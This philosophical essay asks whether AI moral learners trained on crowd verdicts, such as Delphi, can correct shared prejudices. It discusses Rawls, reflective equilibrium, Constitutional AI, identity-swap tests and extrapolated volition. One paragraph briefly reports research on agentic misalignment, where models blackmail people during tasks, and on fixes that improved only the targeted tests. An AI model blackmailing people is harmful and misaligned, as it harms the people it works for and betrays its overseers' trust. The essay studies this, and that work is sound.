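But most of the Grimkés' white neighbours had access to much of the same mixture and went on defending slavery. So human learning shows that a learner can escape a shared error, but it gives little reason to expect that any particular learner will. The Grimkés had also seen slavery at first hand. A language model can learn from the descriptions Angelina later published of the cruelty she had witnessed, but it will also learn from slaveholders who described the same households as kind.

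The sisters became abolitionists because they came to think that some of the arguments they heard were better than others, not because they got better at predicting what people in Charleston would say. After Angelina published an appeal against slavery in 1836, the city's authorities threatened to arrest her if she came home. The threat could keep her away from Charleston without changing what she believed. Training on a community's verdicts also penalises dissent, but it does so by adjusting the parameters that produce the model's judgments, which makes the model less likely to dissent again. Developers could instead reward a model for following the better argument over the more common one, if they had some way to tell which was better.

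## Can filtering and principles correct the judgments?

The simplest way to favour better judgments over common ones is to be more selective about who judges and under what conditions. A developer could train a model only on verdicts that meet Rawls's conditions for competent judges and considered judgments.

### Rawls's conditions and the errors they remove

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* sets four conditions for judges and seven for their judgments. The table groups some of these conditions and compares each with what Delphi's raters did.

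| Rawls's condition | Error it guards against | Delphi's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal intelligence and knowledge of the world | Misunderstanding the case | Probably met in most everyday cases |
| Reasonableness: weighing both sides, staying open to evidence, knowing one's own biases | Dogmatism and prejudice | A label gives no sign of it |
| Sympathy: imagining every interest in the case as one's own | Neglect of people unlike the judge | A label gives no sign of it |
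| No fear of consequences and nothing to gain | Fear and partiality | Mostly met |
| A real and familiar conflict of interests | Opinions on matters the judge has never had to think about | Familiar, but often hypothetical |
| Inquiry into the facts, with all sides heard | Ignorance and one-sided accounts | Seldom met |
| A feeling of certainty | Confusion | A label gives no sign of it |
| The same judgment from other competent judges and at other times | Personal leanings and passing moods | Checked only where several people judged the same case |
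| No conscious use of ethical principles | None: it prevents circular tests of those principles | Unknown |

Several of these conditions mainly remove errors that differ from person to person, such as a careless reading or a private interest. A majority vote would cancel many of those anyway. Knowledge, a fair hearing and sympathy can also reduce shared errors. A rater who had listened to the Roma family whom a landlord turned away, and had imagined looking for a flat in their place, might well judge the landlord differently.

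The filter also removes judgments that aren't about morality in Rawls's sense. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi answered "you shouldn't" to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon", an answer that reflects a religious rule. Drinking coffee involves no conflict between people's interests, so Rawls would have left the case out.

Good conditions can even reveal which verdicts reflect a prejudice. In the thousand-case example, the raters split about 70 to 30 on every case, so the 100 cases of prejudice looked like all the others. Suppose that careful judges are right 95% of the time on the ordinary cases, but still only 30% of the time on the cases of prejudice. The ordinary cases now split 95 to 5, while the cases of prejudice still split 70 to 30. Developers who followed Rawls in requiring stable agreement would set the disputed cases aside and know which verdicts to examine.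 But if 95% of the careful judges share the prejudice, the two kinds of case look alike again, and the prejudice is mistaken for a considered judgment.

Someone also has to decide which judges are competent. Rawls warned that ideologies typically reserve knowledge of justice for a particular race or class, and the traits he requires of competent judges are not exclusive to any group. But a committee of white Virginians in 1850, asked to find well-informed and impartial judges of slavery, would probably have chosen other white Virginians.

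Filtering for confidence can also discard the judgments most likely to correct the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in those judgments. A filter that keeps only confident judgments would remove them.

### How reflective equilibrium revises both sides

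Rawls did not expect filtering to be enough, so in his later method people also revise their principles and judgments in light of each other until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Narrow reflective equilibrium allows only small changes to the initial judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

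Sometimes people revise the principle to fit a judgment. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) summarises Manuel Cordes's example of double jeopardy, the principle in British law that nobody should stand trial twice for the same crime. DNA testing made it possible to show that an acquitted person was almost certainly guilty. Many people then firmly believed that a murderer in this position should be tried again, and the law now allows retrials for serious crimes if there is strong new evidence.

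In other cases, people keep the principle and reject the judgment. Imagine a landlord who thinks it is acceptable to turn away a Roma family because he assumes they would damage his flat. He also accepts that nobody should be denied a home because of harm they have given no sign of causing. That principle explains many of his other convictions, as well as his anger when a bank refused him a loan because of the street he lived on. He has no evidence against this family, so he must give up either the principle or the judgment. He gives up the judgment, and he can explain his mistake, because he had believed newspaper claims about Roma people without checking them.

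Rawls thought such an explanation desirable, though not essential. Unlike the contradiction alone, it gives a person a reason to think that a particular one of the two conflicting beliefs is mistaken.

### Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid

Jiang and colleagues built two extensions of Delphi to supply some of the top-down guidance it lacked. For Delphi+, they selected 78,131 questions that the public typed into the online demo. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 concerned race and 30,000 concerned other identities, such as religion or nationality. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This produced 200,000 new examples to use alongside the Norm Bank.

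Failures on the human-rights probe fell from 1.3% to 0.7% (from about 105 prompts to 57), and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the prompts used the wording "should have the right". The developers chose the questions with social justice in mind, but the annotators supplied the answers. Failures fell because most annotators support equal rights when asked about a particular group. If most had thought that homeless people may not own property, the same procedure would have trained Delphi to deny that right more consistently.

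Delphi-Hybrid directly uses written principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people use in everyday life. They include rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. The program rewords a description of an act in several ways and splits it into parts, and Delphi judges each version and part. Another model, COMET, infers what the act would involve, such as someone's death, and the program uses these inferences to apply Gert's rules.

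The program arranges all these judgments in a graph and draws a line between any two that are logically inconsistent. It then chooses which judgments to keep by making this total as large as possible:

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the program keeps judgment *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *w*ᵢ is that judgment's weight. For each inconsistent pair, *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the program drops at least one of the two. Dropping a judgment therefore subtracts its weight from the score but adds a point for each conflict with a judgment that stays. This is a maximum satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem. The majority of the remaining judgments determines the final verdict.

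Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi on its own classes as neutral. Delphi classes two rewordings and the phrase "mass genocide" as bad, and "achieve a greater good" as good. Two versions each of rules about killing, impartiality and the general moral tone of the words add six more judgments, all negative. The neutral verdict has a weight of 3, so the program gains by dropping it if it conflicts with more than three of the nine negative judgments that it keeps. The final verdict is negative.

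Delphi-Hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on difficult questions from the public demo and 2.0% lower on a sample of the Norm Bank. People can also read the graph, see which rule or judgment affected the verdict, and correct it. This supplies part of what Delphi lacked compared with Rawls's explication.

However, accuracy was still measured against crowd labels. For the difficult questions, the correct answer was the majority opinion of five annotators. If one of Gert's rules rightly overruled a prejudice that most annotators shared, this would count as a mistake. Some of the 2.0% loss could therefore be improvement, but we can't tell from the scores whether it is.

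The rules also could do little to override the crowd's judgments, because the developers gave Delphi's verdict on the whole act three times the weight of a single rule. They chose the weights that worked best on their development data. They say they chose Gert's rules to show that the method works, without endorsing his theory. His rules suit the genocide case well, because nearly everyone already accepts them and Delphi's verdict was a blunder. A community's principles are less useful for correcting a prejudice that limits whom those principles protect, as when people condemn killing but make an exception for duels.

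### Can a prejudice be coherent?

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium amounts to "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". He saw no reason to think that holding a belief firmly makes it credible, and making beliefs fit together does not provide such a reason. Singer's objection about two societies with conflicting theories raises the same difficulty.

A formal model makes it possible to test this objection. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, represent a person's position by a set of commitments, which are sentences the person accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. They score each position with this formula:

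*Z* = *α*₁ × account + *α*₂ × systematicity + *α*₃ × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many implications, and faithfulness is higher when the person keeps more of their initial commitments. The main examples weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10. A program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the weighted score never falls and that the process always ends.

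Their examples use seven sentences without any stated meaning. The following invented sentences have the same logical relations:

1. Every native-born man may vote and sit in parliament, and no woman may do either.
2. Every adult may vote.
3. No woman may sit in parliament.
4. Married women may not vote.
5. Native-born men without property may vote.
6. Widows may vote.
7. Men born abroad may vote.

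Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5, and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, and rules out 4. Suppose someone begins by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5. This position is inconsistent, because married women are adults. In the model, the best position for this person has sentence 1 as its only principle, and the process reaches it. The person began by believing that every adult may vote and ends up believing that no woman may. They now also deny widows the vote, though they had no opinion on that before.

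The new position is simpler than the old one and has no contradictions, so it gets a higher score. The relations among the sentences are symmetrical, so someone who began with sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 would end up accepting that every adult should have a vote. The model selects whichever principle fits more of the other commitments, whether or not that principle is just.

In simulations from 500 random starting points, the process reached the best available score on its own measure 95% of the time. In another 500 runs with varied weights, it did so 88% of the time. Beisbart and colleagues add that whether the process is too conservative, as Brandt charged, depends on how much weight faithfulness gets.

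Later results are mixed. Brun and colleagues report that Andreas Freivogel used the same model to study pairs of people with different initial views. The two seldom reached the same equilibrium, but their positions usually moved closer together and were more often compatible. Far fewer positions could be equilibria than could be starting points, so the method cannot justify every position. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. In their later simulations, convergence was more likely when people communicated more. But people in those simulations treat one another's decisions as precedents, which could spread a mistake as easily as a correction. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of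 the original model and drew no general conclusion about their performance, because the results depended heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

### Replies to Brandt and Singer

Defenders can answer that the suffrage example shows only narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, the person would also have to consider why sex should matter to voting. If they accepted a background theory on which it does not matter, that theory would rule out sentence 1, and they would have to give up sentence 4 instead.

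Norman Daniels strengthens this reply by requiring background theories to rest partly on judgments other than those that support the principles. Suppose a man believes that women lack political judgment, but only because he is convinced that they should not vote. His belief gives no further support to that conviction. If he offers other evidence, people can examine it, as Mill did with claims about women's nature.

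Folke Tersman proposes a stricter filter, which Brun and colleagues also describe. People should stop treating a judgment as considered when they find that someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with it. This would remove many disputed prejudices, though it would leave fewer judgments for choosing between theories. The filter works only if people recognise those who disagree as equals, and a prejudice often consists partly in refusing to do that.

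T. M. Scanlon, another defender, accepts that someone can reach equilibrium conscientiously without being justified in the result. When two people reach different equilibria, he recommends finding where their reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person who starts with unreasonable moral convictions to a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism. The scientist may appear to follow scientific procedure and still reach absurd conclusions, but that is not a good reason to abandon science.

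Singer suspects that a method that can absorb every criticism in this way is close to empty. Scanlon largely agrees, but thinks the method still rules out exempting any class of judgments from revision or excluding any in advance. Beisbart and Brun (2024) argue in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that one version of the method can meet all the main objections, but only if its defenders give up the idea that coherence is what justifies beliefs.

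These replies successfully defend reflective equilibrium as a way for people to think, but not the idea that a machine could correct its raters simply by making their judgments consistent. In Daniels's and Scanlon's versions, the correction comes from arguments and evidence that people bring to the process, so the result depends on how good the arguments and evidence are.

### Combining principles with observed facts

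Another approach is to justify principles independently of observed opinion. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) proposes that AI systems combine such principles with facts learned from observation, and Kim, Hooker and Donaldson developed this approach further in 2021. Facts help determine what a principle requires in a given case, but they do not justify the principle. This avoids the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume warned against, which philosophers often call the naturalistic fallacy.

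Delphi's error about table manners in India shows how this could work. A principle might require guests not to offend their hosts needlessly. Many people in India consider eating with the left hand unclean, so under that principle a guest there should use the right. Imitation is a good way to learn such facts, because what offends people does depend on their reactions.

The same principle might seem to require a landlord to refuse a Roma family if the neighbours would take offence. The system therefore needs another principle that gives such prejudice no weight, and a reason to rank it above the rule about offence. Jiang and colleagues gave this kind of conflict as a reason for preferring examples to principles. Combining principles with facts makes the ranking explicit, so people can argue about it, but does not make it easy to justify.

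*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers adding the premise that "machines ought to have our values", which would make it valid to infer how a machine should behave from what people value. But the premise is plausible only where people's values are sound. In a town where people despise Roma people, it would require machines to despise them too. If a developer restricts the premise to sound values, someone still has to say which values are sound.

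### Training on a written constitution

In 2022 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training language models with principles written in ordinary prose. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of principles, and then learned from the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its preferences replaced human labels about which answer was less harmful. This gave the people who wrote the list much more influence.

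Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic has since moved away from a simple list of rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes at length the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic treats it as the final authority for Claude's other guidance and training, and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

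The constitution does not commit Claude to one moral theory. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, rickmossart quotes wording that treats ethics as "an open intellectual domain" and compares it to unresolved questions in physics and mathematics. rickmossart would have preferred firmer guidance for such an influential system.

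If moral questions are open in this way, most raters can be wrong about them, a possibility that training on verdicts leaves out. The document also has a more practical standard. Anthropic hopes that Claude's conduct will seem sensible and open-minded to many people "across ethical traditions" (quoted in thezvi, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). This should help against a prejudice peculiar to one society, but it offers less protection against errors common to many traditions, such as the acceptance of slavery, which most once shared.

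### Do reasons generalise better than verdicts?

Recent experiments suggest that models learn more from reasons than from examples of good behaviour alone. In May 2026 Anthropic reported on attempts to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model working on a task takes harmful steps such as blackmail. One set of interventions reduced this behaviour in the tests that measured it but did not improve results on a separate automated audit. The most effective interventions taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or used richer descriptions of its character. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems also helped, even though they looked nothing like the tests.

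Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) obtained a related result by training models on documents discussing their "model spec", a written description of how they should behave, before training them on behaviour. Two models given identical training on behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents discussed.

Written reasons can thus help settle what examples leave open, such as whether harsher verdicts on Roma people reflect the raters' values or a bias. A document explaining why ethnic origin is irrelevant could lead a model to treat everyone equally, but one defending the prejudice could presumably lead the model to adopt it. Both studies are good evidence that reasons transmit a developer's values more reliably than examples do. But they measure success by the behaviour developers want, so they provide no evidence that those values are right.

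Anthropic plans for the possibility that its values are wrong or that Claude learns them badly. Claude's constitution prioritizes broad safety over Claude's own ethical judgment, mainly because the company worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. The precaution is sensible, but it limits how far Claude can act on a moral insight that its developers lack.

### Who chooses the principles?

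Jiang and colleagues (2021) argued that scientists alone should not choose a machine's moral principles, because society has not agreed on any. The concern is reasonable and applies at least as strongly to a company with products to sell. But training on raters' verdicts only hides the choice, since it gives authority to whoever happened to do the rating. A written principle has the advantage that outsiders can read it and object.

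People have raised such objections to Claude's constitution. A discussion published by Lawfare covers whether its values are too Western and whether Anthropic's commercial incentives conflict with its mission. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* begins with how and when the document will change. Publishing the principles makes this criticism possible, but Anthropic still decides whether to act on it.

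Some philosophers have tried to involve the public in reflective equilibrium. While developing a theory of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised the theory in response. Other philosophers would use people's judgments about particular cases but not people's theories, because many people have no worked-out principles, and the judgments of those who do may just follow from their principles.

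A developer could work as Wolff and de-Shalit did, and interview homeless people before writing principles about housing. This would include people whom a crowdsourcing site can easily miss, and let them give reasons as well as verdicts. If most other citizens then rejected what the homeless people said, the developer would still have to decide who was right.

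## What evidence from outside the judgments could correct a moral learner?

A developer needs a correction signal to decide between homeless people and the citizens who disagree with them. A correction signal is information, other than a count of judgments, that can show a judgment is wrong. Grammar, mathematics and morality differ in what can provide one.

A grammar learner is trying to match settled usage, so more usage from the right speakers is all the correction it needs. Mathematicians' belief in a theorem does not make it true, but they can catch errors by a method that does not depend on their opinions. For example, the checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It rejects an invalid step even if every expert has overlooked the mistake.

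An AI system can therefore go beyond its teachers in mathematics, and people can confirm that it has. In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about four-dimensional spaces. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean. Because the problem was open, the model had no accepted answer to imitate, and the result could be checked without relying on topologists' opinions. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intend, but that is much easier than checking the whole proof.

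On most views of morality, an act can be wrong even if everyone approves of it. Morality resembles mathematics in this respect, but it has no agreed method for checking answers. In *Moral Learning* (2016), the philosopher Peter Railton looks for a partial substitute in what rival moral theories have in common. He lists six features of moral thinking: it aims to be impartial, general and consistent, it does not appeal to special authority, it guides what people think and do, and it treats harm and benefit to those affected as relevant in themselves. He thinks scientific inquiry shares the first five.

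These criteria are much looser than Lean's rules, and two people can respect all of them and still disagree about abortion. But a learner can use them to decide where it might find evidence that its raters are wrong, starting with how a verdict affects people.

### How acts turn out

Children do not learn morality only by copying adults' verdicts. Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that they learn much of it the way they learn language, by forming expectations and paying attention when these fail. By nine months, infants can work out what someone is trying to do. By the end of their first year, they have begun to tell deliberate acts from accidents. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it unfair or too harmful, and give that as their reason.

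Railton suggests that machines could learn morality by working with people and observing the consequences, instead of simply adopting the preferences of whoever they meet. Suppose raters call it acceptable for a landlord to turn away a Roma family because they expect unpaid rent and damage. Rental records might show that Roma tenants pay on time and look after their flats as well as anyone else. The raters' verdict would then lose its factual support, however many of them had given it. Following the family after the refusal could also reveal harm that no rater had considered, such as children missing months of school.

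However, a prejudice can prevent the experience that would refute it. If no landlord lets a flat to a Roma family, there are no rental records to examine. Railton also notes that young children come to favour what is familiar, and later the people they see as their own group. A machine that worked mainly with one group could develop the same bias. He cites evidence that shared activities can reduce this bias, which is a reason to collect data where different groups work together.

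A learner can also predict a family's suffering perfectly and still give it no weight. Railton thinks a machine could model other people's states without feeling them, provided it gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. A machine can learn from failed predictions what those goals are, but not that they matter.

Railton's account also gives some reason to trust people's intuitions, which may draw on more experience than people can put into words. He polled his students about two versions of the trolley problem. In one, the only way to save five workers is to beckon a man onto the track, where the trolley kills him, and 60–70% of the students said not to do it. In the other, waving five workers off the track also leads a bystander to step into the trolley's path, and 70–90% said to wave. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton infers that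 they were imagining what kind of person would do each thing, though he calls the polls only suggestive.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that intuitions can come from sophisticated learning and we can still need independent reasons to trust them. The argument is especially strong for prejudice, since someone who grew up hearing only bad things about Roma people may have learned efficiently from a misleading sample.

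### Testimony and protest

The people a practice harms often know things about it that others do not. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied how such people, and the movements that supported them, changed moral beliefs about slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her lecture, which opens with John Newton, the English slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade, and he looked back on it with horror only late in life, after the British abolitionist movement began to challenge it seriously. Anderson argues that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until a movement contests their claims.

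In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview mostly about the United States, Anderson explains how protest can be evidence. Many slaveholders, like Fitzhugh, wrote that slaves were happier than workers in the North. But enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to be enslaved. Enslaved people also described their treatment in published testimony, broke tools and left plantations without permission. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar.

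Anderson regards these acts as direct moral evidence because she is a contractualist, who holds that right principles are those everyone could accept. If so, people who refuse to live by a rule give others a reason to think the rule is wrong. Someone who rejects contractualism can still treat the escapes as evidence of what slavery was like.

Testimony and protest are most useful where one group has been speaking for another. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, opposed slavery but proposed to end it so gradually that many people would have remained slaves for decades. He worried about economic collapse and the slaveholders' fortunes. Yet when he argued for women's rights, he wanted them granted at once. Anderson attributes the difference to bias, which an enslaved person could have pointed out to Condorcet.

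In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson examines what happened after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Even slavery's opponents, relying on argument alone, had formed a poor idea of what freedom required. Freed people disputed the terms on which they would work, and in all three countries they won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. Their part in these disputes also partly corrected racist perceptions of Black people.

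But slaveholders also protested abolition and refused to accept it. According to the University of Bath's summary of Anderson's lecture, movements can be reactionary and can fail. A learner therefore needs some way to distinguish complaints about being enslaved from complaints about losing slaves. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a Roma family that fears eviction may never complain about its landlord.

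If the historian Christopher Brown is right, the British campaign may have done less to change people's moral beliefs than to get them to act on beliefs they already half held. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says that it takes little moral insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong. He thinks people commonly justify what makes them uncomfortable because they do not know how to act on their discomfort. His book *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the campaign's rise largely to the crisis of the American Revolution. This interpretation matters a good deal for Anderson's account of moral progress but less for a moral learner, because the escapes are evidence against the claim that slaves were contented, regardless of what persuaded Parliament.

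Anderson compares her methods to double-blind trials, which protect medical researchers from wishful thinking. She says a method that counteracts the biases of powerful people should give more reliable conclusions, but adds that this "doesn't mean that they're necessarily true".

### Swapping the people in a case

A developer can test for some prejudices without waiting for outcomes or complaints. The developer changes only the identity of someone in a case and compares the two verdicts. If *x* is the rest of the case, and A and B are two groups, the gap is

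*D* = P(acceptable | *x*, A) − P(acceptable | *x*, B)

If the difference between A and B is morally irrelevant to the case, *D* should be close to zero. The verdicts still come from people or a model of them, but the correction comes from the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, which is one of Railton's criteria.

In the thousand-case example, each rater is right with probability 0.3 on the cases about the disliked minority. Suppose the developer replaces a Roma family with a family that nobody dislikes, and the raters are then right with probability 0.7. With 101 raters for each version, chance alone typically produces a difference of about six percentage points, so the 40-point gap is easy to see. The same prejudice could not be detected from the vote counts for the original 1,000 cases.

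The developer can look for the raters' prejudices without recruiting new raters, because a model that accurately imitates the original ones will show the same gap when the developer changes the family's identity. Delphi's human-rights probe also varied people's identities, but its developers specified the right answer in advance, whereas a swap test requires only that the two answers match.

For the same reason, the test does not show which answer is wrong. Raters might condemn a poor man for a theft but excuse a rich man for the same one. They could pass the test by excusing both men or by condemning both. A landlord could also pass by refusing every applicant.

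The developer must also decide which differences are irrelevant. Replacing an adult with a child should change the verdict on whether someone may sign a loan agreement. Replacing a lobster with a dog would change many people's verdict on boiling it alive, but people disagree about whether species should matter here. A swap test will miss any error that does not depend on identity, such as approval of duelling among gentlemen who hold one another to the same code. It can also miss a prejudice that works through a neutral-looking detail. If landlords reject applicants from a street where most Roma families live, swapping the word "Roma" changes nothing, because the word never appears.

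### Predicting what better-informed people would judge

Many of these errors would disappear if raters knew more or understood their own motives. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a version of this idea as the goal of a future superintelligent AI. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that these improved versions of people strongly agreed on. Firth's ideal observer and Lewis's theory of value also appeal to judgment in better conditions, but Yudkowsky wanted a machine to work out the result.

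In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense. Similarly, a rater might object to a Roma family because of "noise", and withdraw the objection if she saw that her real motive was contempt.

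This approach adds facts that the raters lack, predicts how those facts would change their minds, and weighs the resulting opinions by strength and clarity as well as number. Yudkowsky allows a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people to counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. A prejudice that most people hold half-heartedly could therefore lose to a minority who care about equal treatment. But a fervent prejudice would gain weight, unless the people who hold it would give it up on reflection.

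The extrapolation itself needs a standard. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, concedes that even terms such as "know more" seem to involve values. It considers what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had programmed such a machine. They might have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Letting the machine's goals drift would not have helped, since not every change is an improvement. The Greeks would have needed a general account of which changes in moral belief count as progress.

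Arbital proposes changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. These are sensible choices, as were the traits Rawls required of competent judges, but someone has to make them. Learning more can also strengthen a prejudice, as when a person reads hundreds of accurate reports of crimes by Roma people and none of crimes by anyone else. Yudkowsky tries to leave such choices to the people concerned by asking which of their desires they would want the machine to consider. Fred might want it to ignore his hatred, but a man who is proud of his hatred might want it included.

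Extrapolations are also hard to check, because nobody can meet the better-informed version of a rater. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Developers can test extrapolations over a short distance. For example, a model could predict how raters will judge the landlord after reading the rental records, and the developers could then show the raters those records and ask. No such test exists for what the same people would think after centuries of reflection.

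To guard against this uncertainty, Yudkowsky thought the machine should act much more readily on a distant "no" than on a distant "yes", and should stop or call a programmer if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. He also warned that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to run one another's lives.

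### Letting people contest verdicts

Developers can test only for errors that somebody has thought of, but people who have to live with a system's verdicts may notice others. Talat and colleagues argue that a right to contest moral judgments is essential to ethical reasoning in a society, and that people cannot use this right unless they know which norms a system applies. Delphi provides neither a right to contest its verdicts nor a statement of its norms. Talat and colleagues add that nobody is accountable for those verdicts. A rater can defend or retract a judgment, but Delphi combines many raters' judgments into new verdicts that none of them gave.

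A system open to dispute would need to publish its grounds, accept objections from anyone it affects and let people overturn its verdicts. The developers would then learn about particular cases they had not thought to test, and people's reasons for objecting. For example, a family could report that a landlord had rejected them because of their street, something the swap test had missed.

The value of an objection depends on who hears it. Delphi+ used questions from the public, but a small group of annotators decided which answers to correct. Homer Plessy challenged segregation all the way to the Supreme Court and lost in *Plessy*. The Court did not reject segregation in public schools until 58 years later, in 1954. Harlan's dissent remained on the record, so people could keep using his argument, but this did not help the passengers or the schoolchildren during those years.

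A majority can also use a complaints procedure against the people it was meant to protect. Neighbours might file a hundred complaints about Roma tenants for every one that a Roma tenant files about a landlord. If the system responds to the number of complaints, it is counting opinions again.

Talat and colleagues would not consider an appeals procedure enough to fix Delphi. They think automated moral judgment closes off debate, and they would call such a model unsafe however accurate it was. They prefer machines that, like seat belts, are safe without attempting moral reasoning, and that leave ethical decisions to people. This objection is strongest where a verdict takes effect automatically. Where people make the final decision and can reopen it, a machine's verdict could prompt debate, though busy officials may simply accept it.

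### Applying the signals to the 100 cases

The 100 cases of prejudice can have different causes, which affect what evidence would help. Suppose in 50 cases, the raters hold a false belief about how Roma people behave. In another 30, they underestimate the harm done by the treatment they approve of. In the remaining 20, they know the facts and still think Roma people deserve less than others.

| Signal | False beliefs (50 cases) | Unnoticed harm (30 cases) | Belief that Roma people deserve less (20 cases) |
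|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Exposes the error if records exist | Exposes the harm if someone follows the family | Confirms the harm, which the raters already accept |
| Testimony and protest | Can contradict the belief | Describes the harm | Shows that Roma people reject the treatment |
| Identity swaps | Finds the gap if the case mentions ethnicity | Finds the gap on the same condition | Finds the gap, but the raters defend it |
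| Extrapolation | Predicts a change of verdict | Predicts a change if the raters care about the harm | Works only if the raters would disown the belief |
| Contestation | Works if reviewers check the facts | Works if reviewers listen to the family | Works only if reviewers reject the belief |

If the raters learned of the evidence and became as accurate on the first 80 cases as on the ordinary ones, the majority of the 101 raters would be right about almost all of those 80, and overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 98%. If each rater's chance of being right rose only from 0.3 to 0.45, the majority would still be wrong on about 84% of the 80 cases, because each rater would still be wrong more often than right. Evidence can therefore change many people's minds and still hardly affect a model that follows the majority.

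Once the evidence had shown that a verdict rested on a false belief, developers could correct it directly without waiting for the majority. They could also correct the last 20 cases, but only by relying on a moral premise, such as that ethnic origin does not affect what a person deserves. Rental records cannot establish that premise. The raters in those cases already treat people in other groups alike, and they would say they have good reason to make an exception here.

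### The regress objection

A sceptic can argue that the same difficulty affects every correction signal, including those that expose false beliefs:

1. Information corrects a moral verdict only if it counts as a reason to change the verdict.
2. A learner must get its standard of what counts as a reason from somewhere.
3. If it gets that standard by imitating people, it will copy any errors most of them share about what counts.
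4. To correct those errors, it would need a further signal and a further standard.

Anderson treats escapes from slavery as strong evidence against the slaveholders' claims. But in 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright attributed them to a disease he named drapetomania. A learner that took its standards of evidence from Cartwright and his readers could have known about every escape and still concluded that enslaved people needed more medical supervision.

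The objection shows that no signal corrects a learner by itself, but adding one may still help, because people may judge evidence better than they judge cases. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on the experimental method that would settle it. Two neighbours who disagree about Roma tenants might likewise agree that payment records would show who pays rent, before seeing them. A model that imitated this agreement would have a standard by which both neighbours' verdicts could be wrong.

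Mathematics also depends on judgment at this level. People use the proof checker Lean because they accept its axioms and rules, and any other checker used to certify those would rely on rules of its own. But mathematicians agree about the rules far more than moral philosophers agree about what counts as moral evidence, and they can fix the rules before knowing which theorems follow from them.

### Neurath's boat

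The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever putting it in dry dock and starting again. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. On this view, a learner can use some of its beliefs to test others and test the first ones later, so it does not need a standard that is beyond doubt.

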